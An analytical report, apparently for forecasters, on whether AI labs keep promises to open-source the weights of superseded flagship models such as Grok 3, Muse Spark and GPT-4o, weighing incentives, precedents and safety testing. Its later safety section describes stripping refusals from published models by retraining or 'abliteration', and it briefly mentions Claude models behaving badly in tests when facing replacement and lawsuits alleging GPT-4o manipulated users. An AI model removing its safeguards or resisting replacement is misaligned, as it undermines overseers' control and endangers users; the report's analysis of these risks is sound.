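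This deadline is firmer than "about 6 months", but v8-small is an internal name, and the article does not match it to a Grok that customers could use. If xAI publishes the model, forecasters may disagree about whether it counts as Grok 4 or a later version. If xAI publishes it but not Grok 3, they would also learn that the company is willing to skip Grok 3. A missed deadline would be xAI's second within a year and would make Grok 3's delay look less like an accident.

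### Muse Spark

Meta appeared to reverse its public position on releasing Muse Spark openly twice in about four months. When it launched the closed model in April 2026, it said it hoped to release future versions openly. In May, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, said the model was unsuitable for open release. On 10 August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

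These statements concern different versions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wang was talking about the model Meta had at the time, and Meta still hasn't published the weights of the original Muse Spark. Version 1.2 was one of the "future versions" Meta had mentioned in April. But a forecaster who treated Wang's remark as settled policy would have put the chance of any open-weight Muse Spark release in 2026 far too low. When a lab replaces its models every few weeks, an executive's "no" about one model may soon be out of date.

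The August promise was also firmer than the April hope, because it named a version and a rough time. In the same week, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer, its small open model, and Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto promising "superintelligence for everyone". Meta had already shipped one open model, and Zuckerberg had made openness part of his public case for the company, so dropping the larger release would have been more embarrassing than quietly dropping the April hope.

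Muse Spark 1.2 was the best model Meta sold when the company promised in August to publish its weights. The successor came out 23 days later, on 2 September (Tenten, *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4*, 2026). If Meta had published the weights within three weeks, it would have opened a current flagship, as xAI did with Grok-1. The model was replaced first only because the release took longer, which weakens the case as evidence that Meta intends to open its models after replacing them.

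Version 1.1 of Mozilla's report on open-source AI comes from the middle of the wait. It charts the ten highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, and sorts them into open, closed and "weights promised, not shipped". The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* dates that version to 15 September 2026, with data up to 1 September.

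The model in the third category was almost certainly Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had promised its weights three weeks before the data cut-off and had not yet published them. Its score was also high enough, as the August ranking in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* places it just below Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which was fifth overall. That ranking already lists Qwen3.8-Max as an open-weight model, unlike the earlier Max models, which Alibaba kept closed. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 among the leading open models in Mozilla's report, which leaves few other candidates. Grok 3 was the other well-known unkept promise, but a model from February 2025 would have ranked far below the top ten by then.

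Meta published the weights 44 days after Mozilla's cut-off, which made the label out of date. Grok 3's absence is an example of a more general problem. Models drop out of lists of leading models as newer ones overtake them, so the longer a lab fails to keep a promise, the less likely such a list is to show the failure. A forecaster who relies on these lists will think that labs keep their promises more often than they do.

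Meta's release came 66 days after the promise. That is longer than most people would take "the coming weeks" to mean, but the delay was small compared with xAI's. The text of Meta's announcement doesn't mention version 1.2, although the file name of its cover image does. On a strict reading that excludes retrained versions, Meta has still not kept the promise.

### OpenAI, Llama 4 Behemoth and AlphaFold 3

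None of these cases involves an old flagship, but they show how other labs have handled promises about weights.

On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would release an open-weight language model in the coming months. OpenAI asked developers what they wanted from it and aimed for a release in early summer. On 10 June Altman said the model needed more time and would come later in the summer, but not in June. A month later, days before the planned launch, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and gave no new date. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

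OpenAI arguably kept its original promise of a release "in the coming months", since August was four months after March, but a promise that loose is hard to break. The release was late only against the narrower targets that Altman set along the way, and a forecaster would have learned more from those. When he said "not June", for instance, he ruled out a month of possible release dates.

Altman also announced the delays before the dates passed, which xAI is not known to have done with Grok 3. A lab that announces and explains a delay probably has people working on the release, while one that lets the date pass in silence may not. This reading is plausible but rests on only one clear example of each. Forecasters can easily check for such updates.

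People expected Meta to release the weights of Llama 4 Behemoth, although the company had barely promised to. On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed Behemoth, a model of about two trillion parameters that was still in training. Meta said it was not releasing Behemoth yet, and because it had opened the earlier Llama models, readers reasonably took this to mean that the weights would follow. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta never published it, and a year later the company's main models were the closed Muse family.

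We can infer little about Grok 3 from Behemoth's failure, because Meta was previewing an unfinished model, which can turn out too weak to be worth releasing. An old flagship has already been shown to be good enough, because customers have used it. The case is more useful as a warning about forecasting from a company's habits. Meta had published Llama weights for two years, and anyone who expected it to continue would have been confident about Behemoth just as the company was about to change course.

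Google DeepMind kept a promise with a similar timeframe to Musk's. In May 2024 it published a paper in *Nature* describing AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, but did not release the code. Scientists protested in an open letter that they could not check or build on the work. Within days Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at the company, said on X that it would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November, days before the deadline.

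DeepMind did only what its promise about AlphaFold 3 said. Anyone could download the code, but academics had to apply for the weights, so the model would not count as an open-weight release. A forecaster who had read only that DeepMind would "open source" the model could have got the timing right but wrongly predicted an open-weight release.

Kohli and Musk both made their promises on X and gave six-month timelines. Kohli was answering an organised group of scientists with a specific complaint, backed by a leading journal's publication policy, while Musk volunteered his date when announcing something else. The pressure on DeepMind may explain why it met the deadline, but one case isn't enough to rule out other explanations, such as the company's habits or the smaller commercial risk of giving a biology model to academics.

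### Which kinds of promise labs kept

An exact date or a stated number of months may be a good sign, since Grok 3 is the only failure among such promises that have fallen due. xAI met its one-week deadline for Grok-1, and DeepMind met its six-month deadline. Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 weights on schedule, and Mistral released Large 4 within two days of its planned date.

But before Baidu and Mistral launched their models, they had already planned to publish the weights, and their staff were working to a product schedule that included the release. Grok 3's release was not part of a launch plan, and it had to compete for xAI's attention with every new model the company was building. The stated date may therefore matter less than whether the lab treats the release as part of a launch.

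The three promises with a loose timeframe of weeks or months (Grok 2, gpt-oss and Muse Spark 1.2) all led to a release, but each release came later than a strict reading of the promise allowed. On a lenient reading, only gpt-oss was on time. Companies that use such phrases seem to mean them, but a forecaster should expect the release towards the end of the period or some weeks after it.

Statements that gave no timing had the worst record. Behemoth never came out, and no weights have followed Musk's "Yes" in 300 days. Meta's hope of opening future versions of Muse Spark came true, but only after the company made a firmer promise in August. Until then, Meta had not said which version it would open or committed to opening any.

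Only the promise to publish Grok 2's weights explicitly depended on a successor. xAI kept it, but took longer than Musk had suggested. xAI has been worse at following the wider policy that the Irish Examiner reported, as it has replaced both Grok-1.5 and Grok 3 without publishing the weights of either. When a lab describes a general rule for its old models, it is safer to wait until the lab applies the rule to a named model before expecting a release.

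The record doesn't support a simple rule that company announcements are more reliable than executives' posts on social media. Musk used X both for the promise that xAI kept in six days and for the one that is now nine months late. Altman and Kohli also made promises there, and their companies delivered. A short reply to someone else's question is a weaker commitment than any of these, because it takes a second to write and the person asking has chosen the terms. Musk's "Yes" should therefore raise a forecast slightly, as a sign that he had not abandoned the plan, but should not count as a second promise.

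### How much weight the promises can bear

If the sample includes only the four named promises about xAI's and Meta's closed flagships, the companies have kept three, or 75%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, so labs could break most such promises or keep nearly all of them. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes four independent cases, and Musk made three of these promises about successive xAI models.

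The success rate also depends on the question's deadline. Three of the four models came out eventually, but only Grok-1 came out within the promised period, even on the lenient reading. Most forecasting questions have a deadline, and their writers often use the date the company gave, which would make the record one in four. Extending each deadline by 100 days from its strict reading would have raised the record to three in four.

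The contrast between models promised by name and the rest is somewhat more reliable. xAI and Meta published three of the four flagships they promised and none of the four they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have many more models that they never promised to open and have not opened. This is partly because a company that has decided to publish tends to say so, and a promise made a few days ahead is hardly separate from the release. But Grok 2 had months of notice and Muse Spark 1.2 had weeks, which is long enough to be useful for forecasting.

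An overdue promise is harder to judge than a fresh one. Among the promises in the table that labs eventually kept, Grok 2's had the longest delay, at most 98 days. Grok 3's delay is already more than twice as long, even on the lenient reading, so there is no comparable case in which a lab released the weights. Musk has not withdrawn the promise, though, and xAI could publish the weights at any time. Whether it does depends on what the company would gain and give up by opening a model that is now nearly two years old.

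## What a lab gains and loses by publishing an old flagship

A lab can publish an old model's weights at any time, so keeping them closed is an ongoing choice, even if nobody at the company discusses it. If it publishes, it gives up any profit the model still earns, lets rivals study the weights, and takes staff away from other work to prepare the release. In return, it may win goodwill from developers, improve its standing with politicians, and make it harder for rivals to charge much for similar models.

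The profit at stake falls quickly once a successor ships, because customers move to the new model. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates the demand. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that petitioners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* cites an estimate that a model's working life has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in line with their number, so labs also save money by switching old ones off.

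The gains from publishing also shrink with age, because fewer developers want an old model and it puts less pressure on rivals' prices. An invented example shows why the speed of each decline matters. Suppose that on the day a successor ships, the old model's remaining profits and secrets are worth $40 million to the lab, and that this value halves every three months. Preparing the release costs $3 million whenever it happens. Publishing on the first day would bring $30 million in benefits, which halve with every six months of delay.

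| Months after successor's launch | Profit and secrets lost ($m) | Preparation ($m) | Gain ($m) | Net ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3 | 30 | −13 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 15 | +2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | +2 |
| 18 | 0.63 | 3 | 3.75 | +0.12 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 3 | 1.88 | −1.28 |

This lab does best by publishing between about four and eighteen months after the successor's launch. After two years it would lose almost no profit by publishing, but its gains would also be too small to justify the work. If the gains halved every three months, as the profits do, publishing would never be worthwhile. Real labs don't have figures like these, but the example shows why a forecaster shouldn't assume that a release becomes steadily more likely as a model gets older.

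The best result in the table, a gain of $2 million, is also tiny for a large lab. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, and a gain that small doesn't need the attention of such a company's chief executive. An old model may therefore stay closed even when publishing it would be profitable, unless somebody senior cares about it. A lab also can't undo a release but can still publish later if it waits, so any doubt is a reason to wait.

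### Costs that outlast the customers

An old flagship competes with a lab's cheaper current models long after it has stopped competing with the new flagship. OpenAI plans to withdraw its remaining GPT-4o snapshots, the dated versions that developers use, in January 2027, and TecAdmin (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. GPT-4o will then earn OpenAI nothing, but if it were free to download, some of those developers could use it instead of paying for Luna.

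The files also reveal how the lab built the model. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1's parameter count and architecture secret at its launch, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes, but anyone could look up both for Muse Spark Open once Meta published it. A rival can use them to estimate what the model costs to run, and so how far Meta could cut its prices. This matters more when the lab's current models closely resemble the old one. Meta shipped version 1.3 only four weeks after 1.2, so the two probably have much in common. GPT-4o's design dates from 2024 and is probably a poor guide to how OpenAI builds GPT-6.

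Competitors can also use a published model to train their own. OpenAI once gave this as a reason for not releasing open models, saying Chinese firms would use its technology to improve theirs, according to Fortune (2025). Rivals can collect answers from a hosted model too, but its owner can detect and block them. With the weights, they can generate as many answers as their hardware allows. Older models are now much less useful for this purpose. Business Standard describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivalling the top American systems, and a lab that can download those would probably learn little from GPT-4o.

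The copyright risk of releasing a model may not shrink as the model ages. A publisher who suspects that a lab trained on its books can search a downloaded model for memorised passages, without the filters of a hosted service and without the lab noticing. If a court then ruled against the lab, the lab could not recall the copies already downloaded. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this risk influences labs, because a company worried about its training data has good reason to keep quiet.

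The staff time a release takes depends on how thorough the lab wants to be. For Muse Spark Open, Meta trained the model further, evaluated it against its safety thresholds, wrote custom code for Nvidia and AMD chips, and listed support for seven popular programs for running models. xAI did much less for Grok 2, and outsiders could still download and run it. A lab that only wants to keep a promise to release a model can do so with fairly little work, though the engineers who know the old model best are often busy with the next one.

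Publishing old work can also embarrass a lab. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) surveyed software that companies sold first and opened later. It found that shame about poor code was one reason projects stayed closed at first, along with security worries and the need for permission from other copyright holders. A weak model can similarly hurt a lab. Business Standard recounts that the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 pushed Meta away from open releases. But Llama 4 was a new model that people expected to be good. Nobody expects a two-year-old model to top the rankings, so embarrassment is probably a minor drawback for most old flagships.

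### Cheapening what rivals sell

Some companies profit from giving software away because they sell something else that people use with it. Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002) explains this in terms of complements, which are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company therefore benefits when its product's complements become commodities, interchangeable goods that many sellers offer at the lowest price they can sustain. Microsoft, for example, kept the right to license its PC operating system to companies other than IBM. Computer makers then competed to sell cheap PCs, and each PC needed an operating system. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell more of its server software.

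Meta fits this account better than most AI companies because it makes nearly all its money from advertising. Cheap AI helps it build features for its apps and helps businesses make posts and ads to run there. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have to charge for their models. In 2024 Zuckerberg promoted Llama 3.1 by saying that developers could run it at about half the cost of GPT-4o. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he also complained about the limits Apple had put on Meta's apps. If a few companies controlled the best models, Meta could become as dependent on them as it had been on Apple.

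Patience argues that open-weight models set the price for everyone else even if they don't win market share. A company that could run Muse Spark Open on its own machines can use that option to demand a discount from OpenAI, even if it never downloads the model.

But this is mainly an argument for publishing a good model quickly. An old flagship lowers prices only while it can still do work that customers would otherwise pay for. The theory therefore explains Meta's promise to open Muse Spark 1.2, its best model at the time, better than it explains waiting for a successor. Waiting makes sense for a company that also wants something to sell, as Meta now does. It charged developers $1.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to Muse Spark 1.1 and $4.25 per million tokens the model produced.

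Patience doubts that Meta can do both, because the company has no cloud business or sales force for large customers, and its free model will satisfy many of the buyers it needs for Muse Wonder. Spolsky made a similar criticism of Sun Microsystems, which sold computers while promoting free software and Java, a programming language that ran on anyone's hardware. If both efforts had succeeded, Sun would have had little left to charge for.

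Models are also less interchangeable than PCs. Spolsky admitted that he avoided a browser he otherwise liked because it lacked one keyboard shortcut. AI Central likewise notes that two models with identical test scores can produce output different enough to break a customer's program. A free model therefore limits what rivals can charge, but it doesn't force their prices down to its own.

Under the theory, xAI has much less reason to publish, because it sells access to Grok and would lower the price of its own product. The theory fits Nvidia better, because Nvidia sells chips and anyone who runs an open model needs them. As the theory would predict, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been one of the most prominent supporters of open models, but Nvidia cannot publish Grok 3.

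### Developers, Chinese rivals and politics

Developers who build on a lab's model write tools for it, find its faults and may later pay for its other products. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, credits the Llama models with giving Meta influence over the industry even as rivals earned more from their closed models. When OpenAI announced an open model in 2025, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said one reason was that customers wanted to retrain models and run them privately (quoted in Willison, 2025). An old flagship would meet that need, but so would a smaller new model that needs less hardware, and most developers would prefer the new one.

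Chinese competition gives American labs another reason to publish. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Business Standard gives the example of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and had to use a Chinese one to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. A superseded flagship helps here only if it is nearly as capable as the best Chinese models. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which leaves out any comparison with Chinese ones. Grok 3, from early 2025, would do little to close the gap with the Chinese models.

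Releases can also support an argument in court or in Washington. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning openness when xAI released Grok-1's weights, and his case would have looked odd if xAI had published nothing. Meta wanted lawmakers to make it easier to train open models in America. Nolan suggests that Meta's August plans were also meant to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reports that critics derided Zuckerberg's essay as fantastical.

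A lab gives up much less by supporting open models in general than by publishing one. In July 2026 a group of companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a letter defending open weights. According to the text in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), businesses should save the strongest models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones elsewhere. That is a reasonable case for old flagships, which can still do plenty of everyday work. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that Musk replied to Huang's post about open models that they had his "full support". The open release of Grok 3 was by then five months late. OpenAI also signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, while keeping its old flagships closed. A forecaster should give such statements very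 little weight unless they name a model.

Anthropic has less to gain politically from publishing. It says it does not want to ban open-weight models, but doubts that they generally help defenders more than attackers. Publishing an old Claude model's weights would not contradict that position, but it would do little to advance it.

### Why Meta published an old flagship and OpenAI and Google have not

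Meta had unusually strong reasons to publish Muse Spark 1.2. The model was good enough to get attention, Meta earned little from selling it, and Meta was campaigning publicly for American open models. Once Muse Wonder arrived in October, Meta had a better model to sell and could more easily give up exclusive control of version 1.2.

OpenAI and Google can get most of the same benefits from gpt-oss and Gemma. They choose the size and design of these models for public release, so they can leave out anything they want to keep secret and avoid competing too directly with their paid products. Once a lab has a model like this, also publishing an old flagship would bring little extra goodwill and most of the drawbacks described above.

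OpenAI's history supports this explanation. Willison records that on 31 January 2025, when asked about releasing weights, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Altman added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. OpenAI did change its strategy that year, but it built a new model, gpt-oss, instead of opening the two-year-old GPT-4.

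The incentives are more useful for identifying which labs might publish an old flagship than for predicting when they will. Meta still had the same advertising business and many of the same Chinese rivals when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. A forecaster could have explained that decision just as easily by saying that Meta had spent heavily on its new lab and wanted to sell the results.

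Once free rival models overtake an old model, the lab loses less by publishing it but also gains less. Few people would still pay for the old model and competitors have better ones to learn from, but releasing it would no longer lower anyone's prices or attract many developers. Researchers who used the model and people attached to it may still value it, but they pay the lab nothing for the weights, so the lab has little commercial reason to take that into account. Grok 3 is probably at this stage, and xAI would mainly gain a better reputation for keeping Musk's promises.

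### Binding dates in older software

Software companies faced a similar choice long before AI labs did. Some sell software under a restrictive licence and open it later, as planned from the start, which Schoen and colleagues call delayed open source publication. They distinguish between releases that follow a fixed schedule, releases that follow an event, and releases that wait for a condition such as funding. Open Tech Strategies, which did the research, says that in the typical event-driven case a company opens the previous release when the next one ships. News reports attribute a similar policy to xAI. The survey found that companies now prefer fixed dates.

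One of the earliest examples is Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents. From about 1998 its developer sold new versions to commercial users and published each one under a free licence when it was about a year old. Sales during that year were supposed to fund further work. In 2006 the company dropped the delay, because its customers were mostly paying to avoid the conditions of the free licence and getting new versions a year early made little difference to them. A delay protects revenue only if buyers care about having the newest version, as many buyers of AI models do.

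The games company id Software used to publish the source code of its game engines some years after the games went on sale. It published the code for Doom (1993) in 1997, Quake (1996) in 1999, Quake III Arena (1999) in 2005 and Doom 3 (2004) in 2011. It kept the levels, art and sounds under ordinary copyright, so people still had to buy the original game to play it on the free engine. A lab can't divide a language model in this way, because the weights contain both the skill and the knowledge that customers pay for. The practice also depended heavily on id's lead programmer, John Carmack, who left in 2013. The company has never published the engine behind Rage, its next big game after Doom 3. A forecast of xAI's releases has to account for a similar dependence on Musk.

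Other companies have made the date binding. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, requires the owner to name an open-source licence and the date it takes over. MariaDB chose four years for its MaxScale software. HashiCorp later adopted the licence for almost all its products. Several companies have used such terms to stop competitors from selling the same software as a service. Sentry, which paid for the survey, says delayed licensing has worked well for it.

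A binding date works because nobody at the company has to make another decision. Users can already read and copy the code, and on that date they gain the right to use it freely, even if the company has changed its mind or been sold. They can also plan around the date. Musk's promise about Grok 3, by contrast, still required someone at xAI to decide to upload the files, and no outsider is known to have a contract that could force the company to do it.

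A licence of this kind would not be enough for closed weights, because the public has no copy whose terms could change. The lab would need an agreement with an outside party. The makers of KDE, a desktop system for Linux, signed such an agreement in the 1990s with the company behind Qt, a software library they relied on. If the company stopped developing Qt for more than a year, a KDE foundation could publish it under a permissive licence. Later contracts required an open version within twelve months of any closed one. Qt's owners generally did more than the agreements required, so KDE never needed to invoke them.

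A lab could do the same by giving a trustee a copy of its weights and instructions to publish them on a set date. It then couldn't stop the release if it later found the model more dangerous than it had thought, which may be reason enough for most labs to refuse. But such a contract would give a forecaster much stronger evidence than any promise labs have made so far.

### Retired but not released

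The best-known campaign for an old flagship's weights concerns GPT-4o, whose conversational style many users preferred to that of its successors. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after users complained, and removed it again on 13 February 2026. The campaigners then had less and less success and reduced their demands.

On 7 October 2026 X user BlueBeba proposed what 量子位 translates as "archival open weights" for GPT-4o. OpenAI would adopt a policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. It could keep the training data, internal tools and post-training methods secret, and it would not have to run the model for anyone. BlueBeba compared this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. He also accused OpenAI of inconsistency for treating the model as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold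 for ever.

OpenAI's position can still be consistent, because a company can lose by giving away a model that earns too little to justify running. GPT-4o also carries a legal risk that most old models don't. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed that November, alleging that the model had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to object to publishing it while those cases continue.

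In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group had made a more specific request, for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence. It argued that OpenAI's safety report had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biology and autonomous behaviour. That report dates from August 2024, so it doesn't cover the later training in the version the coalition wants. The version also matters to users. When OpenAI said in February that developers could still access the base GPT-4o, critics replied that it lacked the conversational depth of the version they had used in ChatGPT, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

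OpenAI had not replied to either request when 量子位 published its article on 11 October, and no later reply is known. The company has answered complaints about access to GPT-4o, and once gave in to them, but it has been silent about the weights, so a forecaster has nothing like a promise to rely on.

The campaign for GPT-4o's weights is also small. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model available in ChatGPT, but 472 had signed a February petition asking for its weights under a research licence. The larger petition had been open ten months longer, but that can't explain a fiftyfold difference. Most of these users probably want a working chatbot. Few of them could run the model at home, so the weights would help them only if another company offered to host it. OpenAI would win back very few customers by publishing the weights.

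As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete GPT-4o. Anthropic has already made such a promise about its own models. In November 2025 it committed to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have interests of their own. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised this as more than other labs had done, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to the old models.

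Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its website, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic has not committed to doing this for other models, because keeping each one available adds to the cost.

None of this makes it much more likely that Anthropic will publish an old Claude. A lab can't release weights it has deleted, so the commitment to keep them removes one possible obstacle. But Anthropic has not promised to publish anything, and by keeping Opus 3 available it has given that model's admirers less reason to ask for the weights.

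## Safety tests, law and government policy

A lab that wants to publish the weights of an old flagship model may first have to satisfy its own safety rules and those of governments. Safety work has delayed one well-known open-weight release and changed the contents of another. No government is known to have stopped an American lab from publishing weights.

### What publication does to safeguards

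A lab trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. If it hosts a model, it can also filter what users send and receive, and watch for accounts that keep asking about weapons. Once it publishes the weights, only the training still helps on copies that other people run.

Users can undo the training too. Some retrain the model to comply with any request. Others "abliterate" it by finding the pattern of internal activity that leads to refusals and removing it from the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss soon after its release. By December 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, without its safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Security researchers also use such versions to look for flaws without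 depending on a hosted model.

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining, or to erase dangerous knowledge before release. Özcan and colleagues want more investment in both, though they acknowledge the criticism that these methods either weaken useful skills or can be bypassed. For now, a lab has to assume that a determined user can use any of the model's capabilities.

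### How Meta tested Muse Spark

Meta tested the first Muse Spark as a closed product. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. This meant Meta couldn't rule out the model substantially helping with one of the company's attack scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex laboratory work. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", the level it requires for release.

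We can learn little from the second rating about how safe the weights would be. Meta relied partly on detecting persistent misusers and monitoring behaviour over time, which it can only do on its own servers. It also relied on refusals. Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, but Meta tested the finished product, which included protections that a downloaded copy would lack. Meta did not test what an attacker could do by retraining the model, because it assumed that users wouldn't have the weights.

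Meta (2026) again reported a "high risk" rating before safeguards when it launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July. The company's own tests therefore supported Alexandr Wang when he said in May that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release.

The tests for an open release are harder. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April, commits Meta to considering attackers who can change an open-weight model through further training. Meta must also do such training itself, in the dangerous field, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the model. A lab that has only hosted a model will probably not have done this work, so it can't just upload the old files and reuse the old safety report.

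Under the framework, Meta tests a model's cybersecurity risk by giving it ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta treats it as "high risk" until it has tried harder challenges, such as breaking into a defended company network. In biology, Meta's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER is safe answers to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% of requests disguised to get past the safeguards. Allowing unsafe answers to as many as 60% of disguised requests seems lenient for a model the company can't recall, although Meta says it may set a higher bar where the risk is greater.

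After the extra safety training for Muse Spark Open, Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met the release thresholds in its renamed framework. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

If version 1.2 was as capable in biology as its two predecessors, it would also have rated "high risk" before safeguards, and Meta could no longer count on monitoring to lower the rating. Meta may have found that the new refusals held up under retraining, which would be impressive given what happened to gpt-oss, or it may have changed the thresholds or judged the risk differently. Meta's announcement does not explain which, and it does not mention retraining.

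Safety rules changed the form of Muse Spark's release and probably its date. The extra training and tests must have taken some of the 66 days between the promise and the release, though Meta has not said how many. Review by an independent board could also cause delay. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in August that the board would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. A forecaster can watch for a decision from that board or a new safety report, but the absence of a report is weak evidence against a release, since Meta published these weights before the full evaluation.

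### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the kind of test that Meta left out in April. It retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, to see what an attacker with money and skill might achieve. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on contests in which players break into practice systems.

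*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field.

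Safety testing also affected the release date. Altman gave it as the reason for the last postponement, 25 days before the release. OpenAI has not said what it would have done if the model had reached "High". A bad result could presumably have stopped the release or led OpenAI to publish a weaker model.

A lab could apply the same method to an old flagship. It would need people, computing time and a trainable version of the model, but OpenAI's example suggests that the work would delay a release by weeks or months. Safety testing is therefore a poor explanation for the long wait for Grok 3's weights, unless xAI has found a problem it can't fix or hasn't started the tests.

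### Whether an old flagship adds any risk

People who favour releasing the weights of older frontier models can argue that attackers gain little from a release if they can already download something as good. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. It found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without having been retrained in a similar way.

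Meta's April report contains some of the best evidence for the argument, although Meta didn't use it to justify publishing weights. The company compared Muse Spark with three open models, unnamed in its summary, on the steps that usually hold attackers back. Higher scores mean greater ability.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
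| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

The strongest open model matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three types. An attacker who already had model A would have gained little from Muse Spark's weights, except perhaps in chemistry.

By September 2026, Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Mozilla data reported by Tom's Hardware. If that gap applied to every skill, an open-weight model would already match any flagship more than four months old. Grok 3 launched over 21 months ago and GPT-4o over 30 months ago, so both are well past that age. Muse Spark 1.2 was much newer when Meta published it, but the open-weight Qwen3.8-Max had already outscored it.

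However, the four-month figure is an average over many tests, and a model can be much further ahead in one field than in another. Muse Spark scored 87.3 on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.5. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark scored 65.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0. Its average score would have been a poor guide to either skill. An open model could trail by four months overall and by a year in the one skill that an attacker lacks.

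Özcan and colleagues object that the comparison is "based on a moving target". Each new open model raises the baseline against which labs judge the next. A long series of releases could therefore add a great deal of risk even if each model added almost none. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

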